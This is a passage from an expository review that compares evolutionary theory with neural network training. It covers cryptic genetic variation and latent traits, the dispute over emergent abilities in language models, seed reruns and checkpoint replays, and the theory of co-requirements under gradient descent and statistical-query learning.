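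*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar test on a protein by Zheng, Payne and Wagner (2019). They let mutations that did not affect function build up in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli*, then selected strongly for green fluorescence. The populations with stored variation reached higher fitness than control populations without it, and their final genotypes were more diverse. Some of the stored mutations were harmful at first, as in the ribozyme, but they allowed useful mutations to arise in a different order.

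Differences between related natural proteins can have similar effects. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four versions of one bacterial enzyme towards the same new function. One version started with low fitness but ended well above the other three, so initial performance was a poor guide to how far a protein could improve.

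### Traits that wait for an environment

In the ribozyme experiment, the population needed both a new target and further mutations. Some traits need only a new environment. Wagner (2017), in *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?*, calls these latent traits, which are abilities that an organism already has as a by-product of something else but cannot yet use. He distinguishes them from innovations that cannot arise until a mutation occurs.

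Bacteria from 5,000-year-old permafrost can live on amikacin, a partly synthetic antibiotic, as their only source of carbon. Researchers also evolved a strain of *Pseudomonas putida* to eat the sugar xylose, and it grew equally well on arabinose. The strain's ancestor could not eat arabinose, and the flasks had never contained it.

Many latent traits come from enzymes that carry out weak side reactions. About 37% of the metabolic enzymes in *E. coli* do this, and according to one computational and experimental analysis, these reactions could help the bacterium survive in 19 additional environments. Neutral mutations can add to these latent traits. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* reports that enzymes can accumulate mutations that leave the main reaction unchanged but radically alter the side reactions. Once a side reaction becomes useful, a few more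 mutations can make it many times stronger.

A simplified version of Wagner's model shows when an organism should have more latent abilities, meaning abilities to use foods absent from its environment, than available foods it cannot use. Of U possible foods, the organism can use a share p_O and its environment contains a share p_E, independently of each other. The organism then has about U·p_O(1 − p_E) latent abilities and cannot use about U·p_E(1 − p_O) of the available foods. With 1,000 possible foods, p_O = 5% and p_E = 1%, there are about 50 latent abilities and 10 unusable foods. Latent abilities outnumber unusable foods whenever p_O is larger than p_E, as for a versatile organism in a poor environment.

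Wagner's examples from the fossil record include grasses, which already existed 30 million years ago but became dominant only when the climate dried millions of years later. Lucinid clams arose more than 400 million years ago but became widespread only in the late Cretaceous, after seagrasses and mangroves had made sea floors rich in sulphur compounds. Bacteria inside the clams use these compounds to make food for their hosts.

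Wagner acknowledges that much of the support for his hypothesis is anecdotal. He also counts the citrate-eating bacteria as a case in which the new trait had to wait for mutations, since citrate was in the flasks from the start. To measure which kind of wait is more common, biologists would need to list the foods an organism can use and the foods in its natural surroundings. They can readily make the first list for bacteria that grow in the laboratory, but the second is harder.

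### When selection does the preparing

The clearest experiments on stored variation concern single molecules, and evidence from whole organisms is thinner. The best-known case in whole organisms involves Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. When stress or a mutation impairs Hsp90 in fruit flies, previously hidden genetic differences alter the flies' eyes and wings. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes similar effects in zebrafish and the plant *Arabidopsis* but reports that other examples of mechanisms that release hidden variation are rare. The appearance of new variation also does not show that any of it is useful.

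Hidden variation can also spread through selection on its other effects. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traced a hidden difference in how the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops its vulva to the gene *nath-10*. The variant in the standard laboratory strain has no visible effect on the vulva under normal conditions, but it changes sperm number and the rate of egg-laying, and it gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. It may therefore have spread because of those other effects. Similarly, the citrate synthase mutation in Lenski's bacteria probably spread because it helped the cells eat acetate.

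Selection can also change how robust a molecule is. Zheng and colleagues (2020) argue that it can favour mutations that raise both fitness and robustness, and that these make further evolution easier. In Hayden, Weikert and Wagner's *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* (2012), selection for a new optimum instead made a ribozyme population less robust, mainly because a fragile genotype spread. A burst of adaptation may therefore leave a population better or worse prepared to adapt again.

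Evolving on related tasks can also prepare a population for new ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA shapes while periodically changing the goal. When successive goals combined the same subgoals in different ways, the populations adapted quickly to combinations they had never met. Selection had acted on the parts throughout, so their fast adaptation did not depend on neutral change alone.

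## What counts as a sudden gain, and what reruns with new seeds show

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the test, for neural networks as well as for the lambda virus. A researcher who calls a gain sudden has to say which quantity rose, whether it rose over training steps, model sizes or release dates, and how much steeper the rise was than the earlier trend.

One measure of steepness, called breakthroughness, comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, apply it to models arranged by size. If the models score y₁, y₂ and so on, then

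B = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²),

with a minus sign if the highest score comes before the lowest. The denominator is the size of a typical step. Suppose six models score 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 70%. The range is 68 points and the typical step is 2 points, so B is 34. If the scores rose evenly from 2% to 70%, every step would be 13.6 points and B would be 5. The formula ignores how far apart the models are in size, so a wide gap between two models can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough.

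### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They mostly plotted test scores against the computation used in training, with a separate model at each point. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

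Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability pᴸ. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the rate of exact matches from about 11% to 60%.

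| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact matches stay near zero and then climb. The contrast is sharper on a test with few questions. At p = 0.6, a model has a 55% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong, so a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

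A biologist who recorded only whether a ten-part trait was complete would see the same curve. But in language models, the all-or-nothing rule comes from the test. Pretraining rewards each correct token separately, so gradient descent can improve the parts of an answer one by one. Natural selection cannot do this when the parts of a trait are useless on their own, and neither can reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer.

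The arithmetic also limits how steep such a jump can be. For p to rise from 0.8 to 0.95, the loss per token (−ln p) has to fall from 0.223 to 0.051, a factor of about 4.4. If each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss, the rise from 11% to 60% requires a model about 130 times as large. All-or-nothing scoring therefore better explains why an ability appears late than why it appears abruptly, unless loss on the task falls unusually fast or the tested models are far apart in size. The biggest GPT-3 model available to Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, had 175 billion weights, 26 times as many as the next biggest.

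Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. Exact matches on multiplication and addition rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image-reconstruction networks by counting an image as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff. They did not claim that real jumps never happen.

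Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a whole sequence of tokens right. For some of these tests, Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

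*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve greatly without any gain in ability. Suppose questions have four options, each correct equally often. A model that always assigns 100% probability to the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a smooth Brier score curve may reflect something other than the ability.

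A flat average can also hide opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) grouped questions by difficulty and found that performance on hard questions first fell and then rose as models grew. On easy questions it rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends cancelled out at first, and the overall score rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

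### Hundreds of runs at each size

Most of the evidence in this dispute came from one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks, of the kind used in language models, from 200 seeds per size on addition and 250 on counting. To succeed at either task, a network had to learn a rule that worked beyond the lengths it had seen in training. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, while the counting networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60.

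At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, although they all had the same training data and settings. Plotting the results for one seed number across sizes could show a nearly straight line or an abrupt jump, depending on the seed. Sharing a seed number doesn't make runs of different sizes related, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in a small network and a large one.

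On addition, the most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also grew gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers (stages of processing) to three, where a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. On counting, single-layer networks never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. An ability can therefore require a minimum network size, but this may be well below the size at which most runs acquire it.

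The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as the network's predictions change. Exact-match scoring alone therefore does not explain the clusters.

As the networks became wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before recovering.

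Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started from two already trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

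When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better, as all runs of the larger model already did at 10%. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not producing valid answers. The split was therefore mostly between models that had learned the answer format, a much simpler ability than knowing the 57 subjects, and models that had not.

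The clusters in the smaller model's results at 10% also appeared in its loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of the same runs' training loss had one smooth peak, so the split came from something specific to the task rather than from general differences in how well training had gone. But the restarts shared most of their starting weights, so they do not show how much 80 models trained from scratch would vary.

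A training run that fails a test may have learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds per setting. The examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that can swim has eaten", where only the second gives a grammatical question. The networks also had to copy some sentences unchanged. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer networks centred on about 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks that scored 0% had consistently learned the wrong rule, so they weren't just slower to learn the right one.

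### How one run per size produces a jump

Suppose a run scores 5% if it fails and 90% if it succeeds, and the chance of success rises evenly over five model sizes. The last two columns show what two labs might find if each trained one model per size.

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |
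| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

With these chances, a laboratory would see one clean jump from 5% to 90% in 57% of cases. In 41% of cases the score would fall back at least once, and in the rest it would never change. The jump is real in the sense that one model has the ability and the next smaller one lacks it. But the model size at which it happens is partly luck, and retraining the smaller models might have produced the ability at a smaller size.

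A forecast for a larger model therefore needs to estimate both how likely a run is to acquire the ability and how well a successful run will perform. These estimates are hard to get for the largest models, which are too expensive to train many times. Results from small networks also don't settle whether large models form such distinct clusters.

### Similar averages, different abilities

Ordinary test averages can make training look more repeatable than it is. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, though two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their loss. But models with similar averages often gave different answers to the same question. On two science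 tests, their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Baherwani and colleagues used these models to measure when individual abilities appeared during training. The step at which models learned to repeat an earlier sequence varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Timing also varied for continuing a numbered list and for identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

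These results came from single prompts, and different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps. So averaging over many prompts can smooth out a jump within one run, just as averaging over seeds can across model sizes.

Other abilities appear at more consistent times. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the timing of the copying mechanism barely varied between three seeds in any of six training set-ups. Three seeds are enough to show that typical timing is stable, but not that every run will succeed. If each run had a 20% chance of failing, all three would still succeed about half the time. Baherwani and colleagues found ten successes out of ten for repetition at each of the two largest sizes, but even that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

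### From new seeds to a true replay

Training a network again with a new seed tests whether the outcome would recur if history started over, as Lenski's twelve populations did. But Lenski's populations began with almost identical cells, whereas a new seed usually changes a network's starting weights. Networks are also far easier to rerun, since each of the addition runs took at most six hours on one processor.

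The citrate replays went further by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. An equivalent test on a network would restart one training run from many checkpoints, with several new data orders at each, and record when the ability appeared. Nobody seems to have done exactly this for an ability that arises in pretraining, but several studies have done parts of it.

Some of them measure how easily a run can be knocked off course. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found a less regular pattern in a small language model. They made tiny changes to the model at ten checkpoints, resumed training on the same data, and followed two of the restarts for longer.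 A thousand steps after a restart from step 2,000, the changed and unchanged copies differed on the most likely next token 27% of the time. After a restart from step 4,000, they differed only 1% to 1.5% of the time. The average loss hardly differed in either case. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether any new ability appeared. They found that small changes to the training program's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as small changes to the weights. A checkpoint used as a frozen sample for replays therefore needs to include these averages as well as the weights.

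Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest match to the citrate replays in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took 37 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems. The table shows six of the checkpoints, each trained with four seeds and rewarded for correct answers.

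| Tokens seen in pretraining | Score before | Scores after, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 8.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5%, 55% |
| 1,469 billion | 2.5% | 12%, 18%, 18.5%, 19.5% |
| 2,098 billion | 1% | 19%, 74%, 79.5%, 79.5% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 61.5%, 87%, 89%, 90.5% |

Scores before reinforcement learning barely changed across checkpoints, but later checkpoints usually gained far more from that training. This looks like the potentiation seen in Lenski's bacteria. However, the checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens did worse than the one at 839 billion. Final scores from a single checkpoint also varied with the seed, from 19% to 79.5%.

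Checkpoints with equal starting scores may still differ in ability. Mao and colleagues measured the starting score from one answer per question, built from the model's most likely tokens. A later checkpoint might answer correctly more often when it samples several attempts, giving reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Scores also depended on the answer format. A checkpoint of a related model, OLMo-3, scored 15.5% under the usual method but 53% when the scoring program ignored everything after its first answer, because the model often went on to write another question. The researchers also trained the model directly on the task, so their experiment shows how readily training could bring out the ability at each checkpoint, not when pretraining would have produced it.

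### Which accounts the reruns exclude

In the simplest threshold account, every run improves steadily and only the pass mark makes the gain look sudden. The addition, counting and grammar results rule this out for those tasks, because the two clusters should then have merged on a continuous measure, and different seeds should have succeeded at about the same model size. The account still fits the GPT-3 arithmetic results, where a finer score showed steady progress. The reruns are also strong evidence against the idea that every model acquires a given ability at the same size.

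The co-requirement account predicts that some repeats will succeed and others will fail, as happened here. But the same pattern could come from one difficult step that doesn't depend on any other, or from silent changes that bring only some runs close to a solution. The single success among Lenski's twelve populations was similarly ambiguous. In the grammar task, it is also possible that two complete solutions compete and that which one a network learns depends on chance. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than final scores. It requires examining the network before the jump and testing whether each part of the ability is useful without the others.

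## Co-requirements under gradient descent

When a trait needs two mutations that do nothing separately, selection cannot favour either one, and the population has to wait for chance to bring them together. A network can also need several parts at once. But its parts are weights, which can take any value, and training normally starts them at small random values instead of zero. Starting with even a little of each part makes the wait much shorter.

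### A product of several strengths

Suppose a network's output is f = w₁w₂…wₖ, the product of k strengths, and the target is 1. If any strength is zero, the others achieve nothing. Training reduces the loss L = ½(1 − f)², and every strength starts at 0.001. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, each strength changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − f) × (the product of the other strengths).

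Strengths that start equal stay equal, so each one follows dw/dt = (1 − wᵏ)wᵏ⁻¹, which is close to dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹ while w is small. Suppose each strength starts at 0.001. For k = 2, w grows exponentially and approaches 1 after about ln(1/0.001) ≈ 7 units of time. For k = 3, the solution is t = 1/0.001 − 1/w, which gives about 1,000 units. For k = 4, it is t = ½(1/0.001² − 1/w²), which gives about 500,000 units. For any k of 3 or more and a starting strength ε, the time is about 1/((k − 2)εᵏ⁻²).

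| Number of strengths | Early growth | Wait if all start at 0.01 | Wait if all start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dw/dt ≈ 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | dw/dt ≈ w | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | dw/dt ≈ w² | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | dw/dt ≈ w³ | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Each wait is the time the output takes to reach half its target. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps, so the longest wait in the table is 50 million steps.

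The output seems to jump at the end. With three strengths, each has grown only to 0.01 after 900 units of time, and the output is a millionth of its target. After 990 units the output is only 0.1% of the target, but it passes 50% about nine units later. The strengths grow throughout because each one receives a signal as soon as the others are slightly above zero.

That signal is very weak. If all three strengths start at 0.001, the initial slope is 0.001², or one millionth. Gradient flow still follows it, but natural selection often could not. If fitness rose one-for-one with the output, a mutation that doubled one of the three strengths would raise fitness by about one part in a billion. Drift would outweigh that advantage in any population much smaller than a billion.

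If two or more strengths are exactly zero, every strength has at least one partner at zero, so every slope is zero and training never starts. This is the closest match to a trait that needs two absent mutations. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, meaning that the surface is flat there but drops away in some directions. Random starting weights almost never land exactly on it.

Starting weights can also be negative, which makes the wait much less predictable. If three weights start at 0.0009, 0.001 and 0.001, the wait is about 1,030 units. If the weakest starts at −0.0009 instead, the wait is about 6,200 units, because that weight has to pass through zero before the output can grow in the right direction. If all three have exactly the same size and one is negative, they shrink towards zero and stay there. Two runs can therefore take very different times even if nothing after the start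 is random.

The wait depends on the number of weak parts rather than the total number. If one of the three strengths starts at 1, the wait falls from 1,000 units to about 7. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves the same pattern for networks with many layers. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at an ordinary scale, the length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε when r is 1, grows like log(1/ε) when r is 2, and grows like 1/εʳ⁻² when r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constants.

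Their proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions (the curves each unit applies to its input) and requires the target to have some direct correlation with the inputs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) and other earlier work had found these waiting times in simpler networks, whose layers only multiply and add. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) solved a model with several such products side by side and found that training completes the products with larger targets sooner, which produces a series of jumps.

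### Finding the right parts

In the product example, the network already contains the right parts and only has to strengthen them. Usually it must also learn which inputs matter. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, where each input is, for example, +1 or −1 at random. The relevant inputs are labelled z₁, z₂ and so on, but the network has no information about which of the d inputs they are.

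Knowing three of the inputs to the target z₁z₂z₃z₄ does not help predict its value, because the fourth flips the sign half the time. No single input, pair or triple correlates with the target, so this is a strict co-requirement. The "staircase" target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ contains the same four-way product but also rewards partial progress. The input z₁ correlates with this target on its own, and once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find.

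The leap measures this difference. Write the target as a sum of products, and let Sᵢ be the set of inputs in the i-th product. Arrange the products in whatever order is easiest, and count how many new inputs each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts:

Leap = min over orderings of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes on the order of d^(Leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. The table gives the orders for 100 inputs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

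| Target | Leap | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 10² |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 10² |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 10⁴ |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 10⁶ |

The product example helps explain the exponent. A unit with 100 inputs typically starts with weights of about 1/√100 = 0.1. For the four-way product, the signal to each relevant weight is roughly the product of the other three weights, 0.1³ = 0.001. Each training step uses one new random example, which adds noise of about size 1. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise to 1/√n, so the signal stands out only after about 1/0.001² = 10⁶ examples.

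The leap also explains why the loss falls in steps. Once the network has fitted every product it can reach, the loss stays level while the weights on the next group of inputs slowly grow. When those weights are large enough, the network quickly fits the next product, and another plateau begins. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on 100 inputs with a target made of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network learned the products one after another, in about d, d³, d³ and d⁴ training steps, as the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 predict. In another experiment, with a five-layer network, the plateaus became clearer as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400.

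Only part of the conjecture has been proved. For inputs of ±1, the same researchers had already proved that a two-layer network can learn the staircase in order d steps and that the four-way product takes longer. That the product takes order d³ steps is still a conjecture. They proved the corresponding result for inputs that follow a bell curve, but with a modified method that trains the two layers separately and limits the size of the weights. The conjecture excludes rare targets whose terms have unusual coefficients and networks built to imitate another algorithm.

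In their proof, if training on a single product stops early by more than a logarithmic factor, the first-layer weights have barely changed. A narrow network then cannot approximate the target, however well it combines its units afterwards.

A staircase helps only a learner that can change its features, the intermediate quantities it computes from the inputs. Methods with fixed features need on the order of d⁴ examples for both the staircase and the four-way product, because learning the early terms cannot change the features they use to learn the later ones.

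### Evolution as learning from correlations

The comparison with evolution has a formal basis. In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of which functions evolution can produce in a reasonable time. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) describes the model. An organism gives a response r(x) of +1 or −1 to each condition x it meets, for example by making a protein or not. An ideal function f gives the best response to each condition. The organism's performance is the average of f(x)r(x), which ranges from −1 to 1.

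In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited pool of variants, and each is tested on a limited sample of conditions. If some variants beat the current organism by a set margin, selection picks one of them at random. Otherwise it picks one that performs about as well as the current organism. A class of functions is evolvable if a single mutation procedure can get close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point, with the numbers of generations, variants and samples growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

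In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when it can be learned from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and receives its average correlation with the target, within some error. A learner that can make these queries can simulate evolution, because a variant's performance is itself a correlation with the target. To show that evolution can also simulate the learner, Feldman built a mutation procedure in which a variant's survival depends on the answer to a question about a correlation.

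*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out that gradient descent on squared error uses the same kind of information. For a network output g and a correct answer y, the gradient of ½(g − y)² is g∇g − y∇g. The first term doesn't involve the correct answer. The second, averaged over examples, is a set of correlations between the answer and functions of the input, one for each weight.

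Limits on correlational queries therefore matter for both processes. Among 100 inputs there are 3,921,225 possible products of four, and no two of them are correlated, so a query about the wrong product gives no information about the right one. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for inputs of ±1, learning through such queries takes computation of at least order d^Leap. This matches their conjecture for training, in which learning the four-way product takes order d³ steps with about d operations per step for each unit, or order d⁴ operations per unit in total. The bound also limits evolution, because testing one variant is equivalent to making one query. Strictly speaking, however, it applies to queries with error and not to training on one example at a time.

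Feldman's equivalence treats any fixed power of d as feasible, so it holds even if evolution and gradient descent take very different amounts of time, such as d and d⁴. Valiant's model also favors evolution by allowing any efficient computation to generate mutations, whereas real mutations are mostly copying errors. The model assumes a single lineage that reproduces asexually and an ideal function that stays fixed.

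Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proved that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function changes slowly. Reyzin describes a later result by Varun Kanade in which sexual reproduction corresponds to making many correlational queries in parallel, which can reduce the number of generations needed but does not provide a different kind of information.

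The measure of performance matters more. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, shows that evolution becomes as powerful as learning from general statistical queries if organisms can respond in degrees, anywhere from −1 to 1, and performance depends on the squared distance from the ideal response. General statistical queries can return the average of any function of the input and the answer together. If f is the ideal response, either −1 or 1, and r is the organism's response, the squared distance is (f − r)² = 1 − 2fr + r². The r² term carries information about how often each condition occurs, whatever the ideal response is.

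This extra information makes no difference if the frequencies of the conditions are fixed in advance, but it can matter if one mutation procedure has to work for all frequencies. Feldman (2011), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, studied rules of the form "respond only if all these conditions hold". He proved that if the number of conditions in a rule can grow with the problem, no single mutation procedure can evolve such rules under all frequencies when performance is all-or-nothing, but one can when performance is measured by squared distance. He thinks graded performance is often realistic because a gene can produce intermediate amounts of a protein, which are likely to have intermediate effects.

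Graded performance can also remove the need to cross fitness valleys. Valiant's original rule allows small losses of performance. Feldman proved in 2010 that when performance is measured by squared distance and frequencies are fixed, evolution can, without ever accepting a loss, reach any class learnable from statistical queries.

Neither measure makes every co-requirement easy. General statistical queries also fail on parity functions, which are products of an unknown subset of the inputs, of any size. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ such products, none correlated with any other. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's model in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, and parity functions failed to evolve, as the theory predicts. For other functions, they found that neutral mutations were essential for leaving fitness plateaus.

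### Ways around the limit

A parity function is hard to learn from averages but not from individual examples. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving systems of linear equations, can find a parity function of 100 inputs from little more than 100 error-free examples. It combines individual examples, whereas a correlational query only returns an average. A learner can therefore sometimes escape the limit by using its data differently.

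One way is to change the loss. Suppose the target is y = z³ − 3z, where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of yz is zero, so squared error gives no initial signal about z. With absolute error, the gradient at the start depends only on the sign of y. The average product of that sign and z is about −0.44, which is a strong signal. More generally, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a transformation of the answers that reduces the leap to at most 2 for some targets.

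Seeing the same data twice can have a similar effect. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on the target z³ − 3z, where z was the input's component along one unknown direction in 5,000 dimensions. The network learned nothing in the time tested when every step used a fresh batch of 15,000 examples, but it found part of the right direction in two steps when it reused one batch. After the first step, the network's outputs already depend on the answers to those examples, so the second step acts as if it had transformed the answers.

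Dandi and colleagues proved that this works for a broad class of targets when the inputs are normally distributed. Their result disproves a side conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much reusing data could help, but not the main conjecture, which assumes a new example at each step. Some symmetric targets remain hard. For example, if z and −z always have the same answer, no transformation of the answer can reveal the direction of z through a simple correlation.

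These methods do not create a first signal for z₁z₂z₃z₄ either. Its answer y is always +1 or −1, so any function of y has the form a + by. If y is uncorrelated with an input, so is a + by.

Adding a useful intermediate term to the target reduces the number of steps needed to learn it. For the four-way product, including z₁z₂ reduces the number from the order of 10⁶ to 10². For a product of eight inputs, adding the product of the first four reduces it from the order of 10¹⁴ to 10⁶, and a full staircase reduces it to 10². In the same way, rewards for simpler operations helped digital organisms evolve a complex one.

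Training text that shows intermediate results could let a language model learn a calculation with many inputs in small steps. If each line multiplies the previous result by one more input, the model only has to find two relevant quantities at a time, even though the final answer depends on many. With only questions and final answers to train on, it would have to find all the inputs at once.

### Attention heads that need each other

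Natural language is far less tidy than these targets, and language models train on a different loss, so the leap results do not apply to them directly. Research on the models' internal workings provides evidence that their abilities need several parts at once. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "tion" when "atten" appears again. Olsson and colleagues found that models acquire this ability over a short stretch of training.

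The usual mechanism has two parts. A head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in a later layer then finds a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. Neither head can do this copying alone, but the first may still be useful by itself, because knowing the previous token can improve other predictions.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar combinations in the Pythia models, where training runs with different random seeds gained the same abilities at widely varying times. Transplanting attention patterns into the checkpoint before a jump gave it most of the ability. They first transplanted patterns for one head at a time, then combined the 16 heads with the largest individual effects.

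The transplant changed only where the heads attended, not what information they passed on. The earlier model could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to it.

Changing more heads raised the probability of the right answer further, so the ability did not depend on a single head. But this is limited evidence for a strict co-requirement, under which changing one head alone should have no effect, because the researchers chose heads by their individual effects. Those heads may have had effects alone because the others were already partly in place, as in the product example. Choosing heads this way could also miss one that helps only when another changes with it.

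In the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, the jump involved correcting an existing pattern. One attention head had been putting much of its attention on the wrong name, "John", and after the jump it put most of its attention on the correct one, "Mary".

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task that closely resembles the leap problems. The model received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each indicating whether a particular set of three input bits contained an odd number of ones. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, each answer is a product of three inputs, up to its sign. The total loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the model learned one of the 16 products. In one drop, two heads learned the required pattern together. Models trained with different random seeds learned the products in different orders and at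 different times.

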